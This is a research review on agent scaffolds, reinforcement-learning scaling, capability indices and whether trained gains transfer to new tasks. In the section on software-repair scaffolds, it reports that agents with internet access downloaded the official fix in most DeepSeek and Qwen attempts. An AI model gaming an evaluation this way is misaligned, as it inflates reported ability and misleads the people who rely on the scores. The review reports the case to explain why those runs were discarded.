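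*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, also found that scores varied 5.2 times as much across models as across scaffolds. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analyzed almost 30,000 attempts on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which tests agents on nine benchmarks. They couldn't tell whether models or scaffolds contributed more to the variation in overall performance. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, which makes the estimate very uncertain. Some of the scaffolds were built for a single benchmark, whereas ShellBench compared general-purpose products, which may be more alike.

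Hardy and colleagues also estimated the reliability of the leaderboard's rankings, on a scale where 1 means no measurement error. Reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves, because a different scaffold could change the order. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, since testing on more tasks doesn't reveal how a model would do in a scaffold nobody has tried.

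Two scaffolds with the same score may still solve different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced the results of 82.1% of scientific papers in each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of this difference may be due to chance, since outcomes also differed between two runs of the same model in the same scaffold in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026).

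One study tested seven models in three scaffolds on software repairs. The simplest scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops when the history exceeds the context window. Claude Code and OpenCode add file tools, long instructions and automatic compaction of the history. On the 45 hardest repairs, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the model in the same scaffold. On 445 other repairs, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was only 0.2 points.

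There were exceptions in both directions. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, whose answers it often cut off, and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model. Liu and Han also had to discard early runs with internet access because the agent had downloaded the official fix in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts. A scaffold that makes downloading easier could therefore seem better at repairing software than it is.

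*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, found no significant advantage for either tool over simpler scaffolds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that pass rates for the same model stayed within 8 points across scaffolds, while tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times.

These small differences are compatible with the large ones on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, where the better scaffold supplied something the other lacked, such as memory of earlier reasoning or far more compute. In software, even mini-SWE-agent lets the model search and edit code and run tests, so the larger products have less to add.

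### Whether better models absorb the gains

Many researchers expect models to learn to do what scaffolds now do for them. Land's brief lead on ARC-AGI-2 seems to support this. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% within days, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5% in July. Land also expects the gap between scaffolded systems and the best single model to narrow.

But this record doesn't show that the scaffold had stopped helping, because that would require running it with the newer models. The product may also now do some of the search internally. An earlier preview of Deep Think cost $77.16 per task, twice as much as Land's system.

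A scaffold's gains can shrink simply because a stronger model has fewer failures left to correct. If a scaffold's checks correct half of a model's failures, a model that succeeds 40% of the time gains 30 points, while one that succeeds 90% of the time gains only 5. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. Either absorption or having fewer failures left to correct could explain this drop. By contrast, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) summarizes a comparison by Hu and colleagues in which stronger models gained more from the richer scaffold on open-ended work in code repositories.

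*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested the claim that better models depend less on the scaffold by running five models in three scaffolds on a set of questions for general assistants. Starace registered this claim as a prediction beforehand, but the results went against it. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds, though models from other companies didn't show the same advantage.

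*Harness-Bench* (2026) found that, across ten models, better ones varied less between scaffolds on one measure (a correlation of −0.73) but not on the share of tasks with full credit (+0.16). On ARC-AGI-3, better memory added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 36 for the stronger GPT-6 Astra, although the two were tested on different sets of games. Scaffolds seem to become unnecessary on tasks that better models have nearly mastered, but they seem to help again on harder tasks.

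### Errors over long tasks

Scaffolds can help most on long tasks because errors compound. To have a 90% chance of completing 50 steps without an error, a model needs 99.8% reliability per step.

A scaffold can make each step more reliable by checking it. The table is based on the assumptions that the model gets a second try whenever the check finds an error, that the second try also succeeds 90% of the time, and that the check never rejects correct work.

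| | Reliability per step | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 90% | 0.5% |
| Check that finds 80% of errors | 97.2% | 24% |
| Check that finds 99% of errors | 98.9% | 58% |

An almost perfect check therefore helps nearly as much as reducing the model's errors by 90%, which would give about 60%. In practice, second tries help less because a model often repeats its mistake, as Land's candidates did when they agreed on a wrong answer.

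In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons. His model assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing, or hazard, for each minute the task would take a human. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of 52 seconds. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15, reasonably close to the predicted 19. The model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two.

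Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that raises t/T₅₀ to a power k. The constant-hazard model is the case k = 1, and a k below 1 means failure becomes less likely as the agent gets further into the task. Hamilton found a k of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. The table shows what these values imply if both have a 50% horizon of one hour.

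| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 3% | 14% |

Agents thus do better on long tasks than the first model predicted, but worse on short ones. The 99% horizon falls from 52 seconds to about 3 seconds. Ord considers the 3-second estimate deeply uncertain, because METR's curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times longer.

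One possible reason the hazard falls is that agents can recover from mistakes. The original model treats every failure as final, which is wrong when an agent can discover late that an earlier step failed and go back to fix it. Ord suggests that humans may be better at this. Checking the work after each step also lowers the hazard but can leave it constant, as in the 50-step example.

But the hazard can also seem to fall when agents never correct their mistakes, so a value of k below 1 doesn't show that they do. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half two hours. The average success rate is 48% on one-hour tasks and 13% on four-hour tasks, although a constant hazard fitted to the first figure would predict 5% for the second. The difference arises because the long tasks that agents complete are mostly of the easier kind.

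### Training inside the scaffold

Training can affect a comparison between scaffolds even when the weights are fixed, because developers run RL inside scaffolds. OpenAI trains its models to reason before each action with access to their earlier reasoning. The Standard harness removes that reasoning, so the model works under different conditions from those it was trained in. The 36-point difference for Astra therefore reflects both how useful memory is in general and how well the scaffold matches the model's training.

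Training can make a model more or less dependent on a scaffold. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while base models varied far less. By contrast, the difference between two scaffolds for Xiaomi's small Qwen model shrank from 24 points to less than two after distillation.

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested how much of a scaffold's benefit a model can learn through training. Student models the same size as the scaffolded teacher still performed worse, while larger students, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper's theoretical explanation is that, if an unproven conjecture about computational complexity holds, no training can enable a model that reasons only briefly to carry out certain searches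 that a scaffold performs over many steps. Such a model has to reason for longer to do without the scaffold, which moves some of the compute from the scaffold's loop into the model's reasoning.

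## What the published record of frontier models shows

No public experiment varies pretraining or RL at the scale of the largest commercial models, so outsiders have to work from the few charts, occasional remarks about compute, and test scores that the companies release. In October 2025, Toby Ord used this material to argue that RL would soon become too expensive to scale much further. Models have kept improving at about the same pace since then, but the reasons are hard to establish from outside.

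### How much compute goes into reinforcement learning

The RL that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Ord writes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, had about ten times as much RL as its predecessor o1. He relies on a chart from the launch video, and OpenAI hasn't published the absolute amounts. Ord also reports a widespread belief that even o3's RL took much less compute than the roughly 10²⁵ FLOP of its pretraining. In July 2025, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart suggesting that its RL had taken about as much compute as its pretraining.

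According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the company gave its coding model Composer 1.5 twenty times as much RL as Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model. Post-training used more compute in total than the base model's pretraining. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85% of the compute went into "additional training and RL" on an open base model. If the other 15% is the base model's pretraining, Cursor's own training used almost six times as much compute as that pretraining.

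Another developer had already paid for that pretraining, and Cursor wanted a model specialized for programming. A company building a general model from scratch might choose a very different split. Cursor's figures also cover more than RL, since Composer 2, for example, first went through continued pretraining on code. There is no public estimate of RL's share for the closed frontier models of 2026.

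### Ord's estimate of the returns

Ord starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1 in September 2024. Both show o1's score on AIME, the mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale. One varies the compute used for RL, and the other varies the compute used to answer the questions. The points lie close to straight lines, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points. If it adds b points, then a gain of Δ points takes

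10^(Δ/b)

times as much compute.

On the inference chart, a hundredfold increase in compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. On the RL chart, the same increase raised it from about 33% to 66%, which Ord treats as half the slope, or 15 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much RL compute, compared with 100 times as much inference compute.

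The chart from the o3 launch shows a similar slope. The score rose from about 26% to 88% while RL compute grew 10,000-fold across the two models. Ord also compared o1 and o3 at different lengths of reasoning and found that o3 needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. Increasing RL tenfold therefore improved the score about as much as tripling inference, which is consistent with the slopes.

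Ord compares RL with pretraining using the steps from GPT-1 to GPT-4, in which each new model took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Two earlier studies estimated that inference compute must grow about 1,000-fold, or three tenfold increases, to match a 100-fold increase in training compute. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, matching one GPT-sized step would take six, or 1,000,000 times as much RL compute.

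These poor returns mattered little while RL was a small part of the training budget. The table shows how total training compute changes when a developer uses ten times as much RL and leaves pretraining unchanged.

| RL compute before, relative to pretraining | RL compute after | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 times |
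| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2 times |

Ord estimated that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold by late 2025, while total training compute had at most doubled. Another millionfold increase in RL would also multiply the total by about a million. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs, that would mean replacing each GPU with five 200,000-GPU data centres and using five years of the world's electricity. Ord concluded that RL could not be scaled much further without a large increase in total training compute. In the paper version, published a month after the essay, Ord allowed for "another jump or two in reasoning ability" from 10 or 100 times more RL.

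### How far the estimate can be trusted

The compute estimate depends exponentially on the slope, so a small error in reading the slope changes the estimate a lot. A rise from 33% to 66% is 16.5 points for each tenfold increase, not 15. At 16.5 points, the 60-point gain takes about 4,300 times as much RL compute instead of 10,000. The o3 chart gives 15.5 points and a factor of about 7,400. All three estimates support Ord's claim that RL scales worse than inference on this test, but the millionfold figure multiplies the uncertainty in the exponent. One of the two studies behind the millionfold figure also measured programs that play board games.

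The evidence also covers few tasks. OpenAI has published training curves of this kind only for AIME. Ord's comparison of o3 with GPT-5 extends to software repairs and graduate-level science, where GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens to match o3. He notes that this would be consistent with another tenfold increase in RL. But OpenAI hasn't said how much RL it used to train GPT-5, and a better base model could have had the same effect.

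The most detailed reply to Ord is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Epoch objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes and that the charts contain only a few points. The first objection is weak because Ord's November paper already included a version of the o1 charts with relative numbers, which confirm the hundredfold range.

Epoch's objection about algorithms is more serious. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the ScaleRL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, an older RL algorithm, on comparable tests. If a better recipe raised OpenAI's slope from 15 points to 30, the required increase in RL compute would fall from 10,000-fold to 100-fold, the same increase that inference requires. The experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they don't show that OpenAI achieved a similar improvement. But Epoch notes that OpenAI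 had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the budget, and has probably used it more efficiently since.

A straight line also can't continue all the way to 100%. Ord thinks it is the middle of an S-shaped curve, like the one Khatri and colleagues fitted. A model that already scores 88% on AIME can't gain another 15 points there from ten times more RL, even if it gains much more on harder problems. According to Epoch AI, developers have also applied much of their later RL to new subjects, and a curve for one mathematics test can't show the effect of that training.

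Epoch AI nevertheless agrees with Ord that inference often gives better returns than RL on tasks a model can already solve by thinking for longer. They disagree mostly about tasks the model can't yet solve and how long the higher costs last.

### Gains from RL and gains from longer reasoning

RL can raise a model's scores by helping it do better with the same number of tokens and by teaching it to make good use of many more. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate these effects by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He assumes that Anthropic built the newer model from the older one.

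He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it used and got nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale. The earlier model fell slightly below each line. The gap between its score and the line at the same number of tokens is the gain from RL alone, and the rise along the rest of the line is the gain from longer reasoning.

| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
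|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest problems in MATH | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

An earlier analysis by two Epoch researchers attributed about half the gain to each. They measured the effect of RL by switching off the newer model's reasoning. Even then, it produced about twice as much text as the older model, so their estimate for RL included some benefit from longer answers. Ord's method removes that benefit. If Anthropic also improved the base model between the two releases, the gain from RL would be smaller still.

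These percentages don't show what would happen without RL. The older model had no training in using thirty times as many tokens, and it might have gained little from them. The 28 points on the MATH problems therefore depended on both the RL and the extra tokens. Ord accepts that RL made the longer reasoning possible, but he points out that the extra tokens add to the cost of every use.

### Whether the higher cost of use lasts

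Epoch AI replies that this cost falls quickly for any fixed level of performance. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on the FrontierMath problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell threefold, which is equivalent to about fivefold over a year. Epoch roughly estimates that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

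Costs have fallen partly because smaller models learn from larger ones by distillation, developers train models to reason more concisely, and better hardware and software make each token cheaper. Epoch notes that distilled models do especially well on benchmarks but seem more brittle elsewhere, so the real savings may be smaller than benchmarks suggest.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress in top scores required more expensive models. A fixed task therefore gets cheaper each year, but always using the best model may get more expensive.

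Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons a model may use more tokens. It may reason longer about the same task, or it may now complete larger tasks, for which people also charge more. Redwood estimates that frontier models do tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a human would cost, and finds that this share hasn't risen as the models improved. If a professional charges $400 for a four-hour task, the model's attempt costs $12. With one failure for every success, a completed task costs $24, plus the cost of checking which attempt worked.

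If Redwood's 3% figure is right, models could use many times more compute per task before they became more expensive than people, and rising inference costs would limit progress later than Ord's argument suggests. But the figure applies to tasks that models complete half the time, and to the kinds of task METR tests, most of which have clear criteria for success.

### Progress since the prediction

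The best available check on a slowdown is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from nearly 40 benchmarks. Single benchmarks don't cover long periods, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. An index can link them by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. In a related index for mathematics, Epoch gives the probability that a model of ability θ answers question j correctly as

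1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ))),

where bⱼ is the difficulty of the question and aⱼ is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. With aⱼ = 1, a model answers a question correctly 50% of the time if its ability equals the difficulty, and 88% of the time if its ability is two units higher. Models that took different tests can then share a scale as long as the tests overlap enough. On the Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

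Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In a later analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, it found a steady rise of 14 points a year among record-setting reasoning models and 6 points a year among earlier models without reasoning. The table uses scores from the later analysis to show progress over shorter periods.

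| Period | Type of model | First and last record | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2024 | Non-reasoning | GPT-4 (126.2), Claude 3 Opus (126.5) | 0.3 |
| February 2024 to February 2025 | Non-reasoning | Claude 3 Opus (126.5), GPT-4.5 (137.6) | 11 |
| September 2024 to October 2025 | Reasoning | o1-mini (136.6), GPT-5 Pro (150.3) | 13 |
| October 2025 to June 2026 | Reasoning | GPT-5 Pro (150.3), Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 18 |

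The last row begins in the month of Ord's essay and shows no slowdown. Its rate somewhat overstates the pace of progress because the period ends on the day of a new record. No model in Epoch's data had beaten Claude Fable 5 by 1 September, and extending the period to that date gives 13.5 points a year, close to the long-run trend.

This result rules out a slowdown by the summer of 2026, but Ord hadn't clearly predicted one by then. He had allowed for one or two more jumps, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they have already made them. He also expected further gains to come mainly from longer reasoning, and the index doesn't hold the number of tokens constant. It therefore counts a higher score as progress whether the model got it from better weights or from using five times as much inference.

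### Why the index can't assign credit

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted scores up to six months ahead. For the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index, two straight lines did best overall, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Developers began to use more RL, more inference compute and long written reasoning within the same few months, so Epoch doesn't attribute the change to any one of them.

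The acceleration that Epoch dates to April 2024 began five months before the first reasoning models came out. As the table shows, models without reasoning then gained 11 points in a year, not far below the rate for reasoning models. Their average is only 6 points a year because it also includes a year of almost no progress. The early scores are uncertain (the 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130), and some of the later models may have learned from reasoning models' output. Even so, something other than the switch to reasoning probably contributed to the acceleration.

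Comparing models from the same developer gives a better estimate of what the switch itself added. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model, scored 139.7 a month later. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its largest Qwen3 model. The version that reasons before answering scored 144.8, and the version that answers directly scored 139.0. Each difference is about 6 points, equal to five or six months of progress at the frontier, and includes the benefit of longer answers as well as that of the training.

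Record scores rose by another 26 points between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5. Both are reasoning models, so the initial switch to reasoning models can't explain that rise. More RL may explain much of it, but better base models, more inference and better data are also possible causes. A model's RL budget also doesn't predict its score very well. Grok 4 scored 146.9 and o3 scored 147.1, although RL apparently took a much larger share of the compute for Grok 4.

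The index is also a weaker measure of general capability than its name suggests. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that showed acceleration all focus on programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers and RL is easy to apply. A fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, didn't accelerate. Models get only five attempts at each task and have no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent RL hasn't aimed at such conditions. Epoch also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

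### Whether pretraining stalled

Ord credits RL with keeping progress going after pretraining scaling stalled. In his view, the leading developers used to increase training compute more than tenfold a year and now increase it less than threefold, and each tenfold increase also brings less practical benefit. He doesn't claim that the scaling laws failed. A model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes would keep getting better at predicting nursery rhymes without becoming more useful. He thinks models that have already learned from most books may gain similarly little from more online comments.

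The main case is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with about ten times the compute of GPT-4, released in February 2025 and soon withdrew. It scored 137.6 on the Capabilities Index, five points less than o1 had scored two months earlier. GPT-5 then reached 150 with less training compute than GPT-4.5. According to estimates that Ord cites, OpenAI's leading model after that release had taken only about twice as much compute as the original GPT-4.

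GPT-4.5 was less than a full GPT generation ahead of GPT-4, since each full generation took about 100 times as much compute as the last. It scored 11 points higher than the original GPT-4, though some of that gain must have come from two years of better methods, because the cheaper GPT-4o had already gained about 3 points by May 2024. OpenAI never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5. If reasoning had added 6 points, as it did for DeepSeek and Qwen, GPT-4.5 would have reached about 144, more than o1 but less than o3. The chess experiments suggest that a better base model could have gained more than 6 points.

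Ord asks why OpenAI didn't build that reasoning version if the base model was so good. The likely reason is cost, since a larger model needs more compute for every token, and RL on long tasks requires billions of tokens before the first customer uses the result. Memory was another obstacle. A model with 7 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 7 terabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has about 1.5 terabytes, so the model would have to be split across five such servers. The racks that Nvidia began to deliver in 2025 each hold 13.7 terabytes, so one rack could run the whole model. Companies may have stopped enlarging their base models because they couldn't use larger ones economically, and resumed when the hardware improved.

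Some statements from 2026 suggest that pretraining is still improving. In November, OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its pretrained models had fallen over time and proposed perplexity as a measure of the pace of AI progress, as the blogger Zvi noted in *AI #196*. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Under the Chinchilla formula, using 100 times Chinchilla's compute would lower it from 7.2 to 6.6. Falling perplexity shows that prediction is improving, but not whether larger runs, better data or better methods are responsible. Cursor, forecasting the performance of its own product, expects a "major leap in model capability" from training on Colossus 2, a data centre with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips.

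Cursor trained Composer 2 by continuing the pretraining of Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters, and then applying large-scale RL. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a lower pretraining loss led to better performance after RL. Shen and colleagues had found the same in chess models and in a language model with about a billion parameters. The Composer 2 result concerns only code, but it suggests that the quality of the base model still matters after RL at commercial scale.

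### The part played by mid-training

Continued pretraining on selected text of this kind is called mid-training, and some of the gains that people credit to RL may come from it. The K2 Team used about 11% of its largest model's training tokens for mid-training, enough to teach a model a lot about reasoning and tool use before RL begins. In experiments by Akter and colleagues, the model pretrained with reasoning data was still far ahead of the one pretrained without it after both went through the same RL. Someone who saw only the final models could easily have attributed the gap to RL.

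Public accounts of compute often don't report mid-training separately. Cursor's 85% figure for Composer 2.5 combines it with RL, though the K2 Team does report it separately. The effects of the two stages are also hard to separate when comparing released models, because a new version may have had more of both.

Scores taken between training stages would help show how much each stage contributes. MiMo-V2.6-Pro began its RL run with four-fifths of the DeepSWE score it had at the end, but that share reflects pretraining, mid-training and SFT together. Testing the model before mid-training wouldn't cleanly separate their contributions, because a base model can fail a repair even if it has most of the necessary knowledge.

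## Tests of whether gains carry over to untrained tasks

Outsiders can't tell from the record of released models how general their gains are, because they don't know which tasks the developers trained on. In a transfer experiment, researchers choose the training tasks and then test the model on different ones. Success is stronger evidence of general capability when the test tasks differ more from the training tasks. For example, a card game with one changed rule is a much easier test than a new kind of work.

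### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, gave a model with 11 billion parameters four playing cards and asked for an equation that uses each card once and equals 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this rule. In a second task, the model had to follow directions through city streets. Its possible moves were compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Other versions of the tasks changed the pictures instead of the rules. After an initial round of SFT, the model received either RL or more SFT, with equal compute.

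| Test | Start | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards with new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Pictures of cards in the other colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Streets with new direction words (steps correct) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Street images from new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

All four tests are close to the training tasks. A score of 1.3% is far below what guessing among a handful of directions would give, so the SFT model was probably still answering with compass points instead of following the changed instruction. This may be simple to fix. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that varying the instructions during SFT gave strong results on new variants, and that adding worked reasoning let SFT match or beat RL. In Chu and colleagues' experiments, RL failed without initial SFT because the base model's rambling answers earned no reward, and it couldn't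 fix a model that had already had too much SFT.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested models on tasks much further from the training tasks. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, one by SFT on a larger model's correct solutions and the other by RL with a reward for right answers. The table gives average scores over four tests of each kind.

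| Tests | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, medicine, programming and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions, common sense and false claims | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for RL in the second row, but the four RL scores average 51.0.) One planning test accounts for much of the gain in that row. Its score rose from 10.7 to 68.6 with SFT and to 65.4 with RL. Because the training was on mathematics, this rise looks more like learning to answer in the required form than learning to plan. On the other three tests, SFT added about one point and RL added between nine and ten.

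The last row mainly shows how well each method preserved existing abilities. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that many comparisons measure whether training damages old abilities, not whether it creates new ones that carry over. RL did less damage here and changed the model's token probabilities less. But the eight-point rise after RL may overstate how well its gains transfer, because a raw base model can improve on almost any test simply by learning to answer questions properly. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), 100 steps of RL on mathematics raised accuracy by 1.74% in mathematics and lowered it by 0.31% in other fields, and the gap widened with further training.

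SFT also had less to learn from in most of these comparisons, since in RL the model generates many of its own attempts at each problem. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, gave SFT the same total budget of attempts as RL and found that it generalized equally well. When they also drew the SFT data from several sources instead of one larger model, SFT generalized better than RL. If this holds beyond the Qwen models they used, much of RL's reputation for generalizing better comes from the amount and variety of its data. Bugs in training software can also make comparisons of training methods unreliable. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), some methods seemed to beat the usual sequence of SFT followed by RL only because of such bugs.

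### Agents in unfamiliar environments

An agent in a new environment faces different tools and feedback as well as different questions. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models by RL in one environment at a time and tested them in five: online shopping (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), household chores in text (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). These are the scores for a 7-billion-parameter model, with the training environment in bold.

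| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

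The average gain was 41 points in the trained environment and 3.4 points in the others. Skills carried over far better between tasks in the same environment. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised the score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

Some of the larger effects between environments have plausible causes. The agent trained on SearchQA learned to write better search queries, which also helps in a shopping environment. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the agent trained there came to depend on that list, so it did badly in a shopping environment without one.

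*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for a Llama model in four environments. RL added 20 to 61 points in the trained environment, but 16 of the 18 scores in other environments fell. Part of this drop is forgetting rather than failed transfer. In one set of runs, a short round of RL first taught the model to use WebShop, and training on household chores then cut its WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.2%.

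Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, preserved agents' other skills better than training on a more realistic household simulator did. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because Sokoban's descriptions contain more information and its solutions need more planning. To test the first idea, they added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the text the agent saw. With these details, WebShop performance after training on household chores was 23.8% instead of 15.2%, still well below its level before training.

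Another experiment added a round of SFT before RL, similar to mid-training, on data from every environment except Sokoban. This protected the skills the SFT covered but made the omitted one more likely to decline. RL on Sokoban lowered the WebShop score only from 38.3% to 34.0%, compared with a fall from 34.4% to 15.0% without the SFT. RL on WebShop lowered the Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0%, whereas without the SFT it had hardly changed.

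Experiments on tool use are more encouraging. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), a model trained on customer support in one simulated company improved by 7.4% on a retail support test, which is similar to its training, and by 4.5% on a test of calling several software functions at once. It also improved on Toolathlon, whose tasks include managing servers and grading assignments. In *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026), skills learned by RL on film-related tools helped with all 20 categories of tool left out of the RL, though from a low base. Success with advertising tools, for example, rose from 0% to 16.7%. *OpenVisTool* (2026) reports gains in new fields for models trained to use image tools, but it compares them with untrained models that had no tools, so access to the tools may explain some of the gain.

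Transfer may also depend on what the model learned before RL. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) attributes the strong transfer between mathematics, code and science to how common all three are in pretraining data. If so, RL on one of them could help the model use what it already knows about the others, but it would help less in a field with little written about it.

### Why computer use lags behind coding

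On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asks why agents have improved so much more slowly at computer use (working through ordinary applications and websites) than at coding. Both are easy to verify, since a program can check whether an agent ordered the right item just as it can check whether code passes its tests.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab, has 108 such tasks, with a median length of about 1.6 hours for a skilled person. In one, the agent files an expense claim, which involves reading the policy, matching receipts with bank charges, finding employee details in an old report and reacting to an email that arrives halfway through. Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints. The agent must pass all of them to complete a task fully, but it gets partial credit for the share of the work it does. The table also includes results for two models from their developer's own report,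 *Qwen-CUA* (2026).

| Model | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen-CUA | 18.5% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

The top two differ by less than one task. Some later scores aren't comparable. *RSIAgent* (2026), for example, uses a subset of 82 tasks. The gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also differs between the two measures. On the tasks they failed to finish, both earned a little over 40% of the credit on average, so Opus led almost entirely because it finished more tasks.

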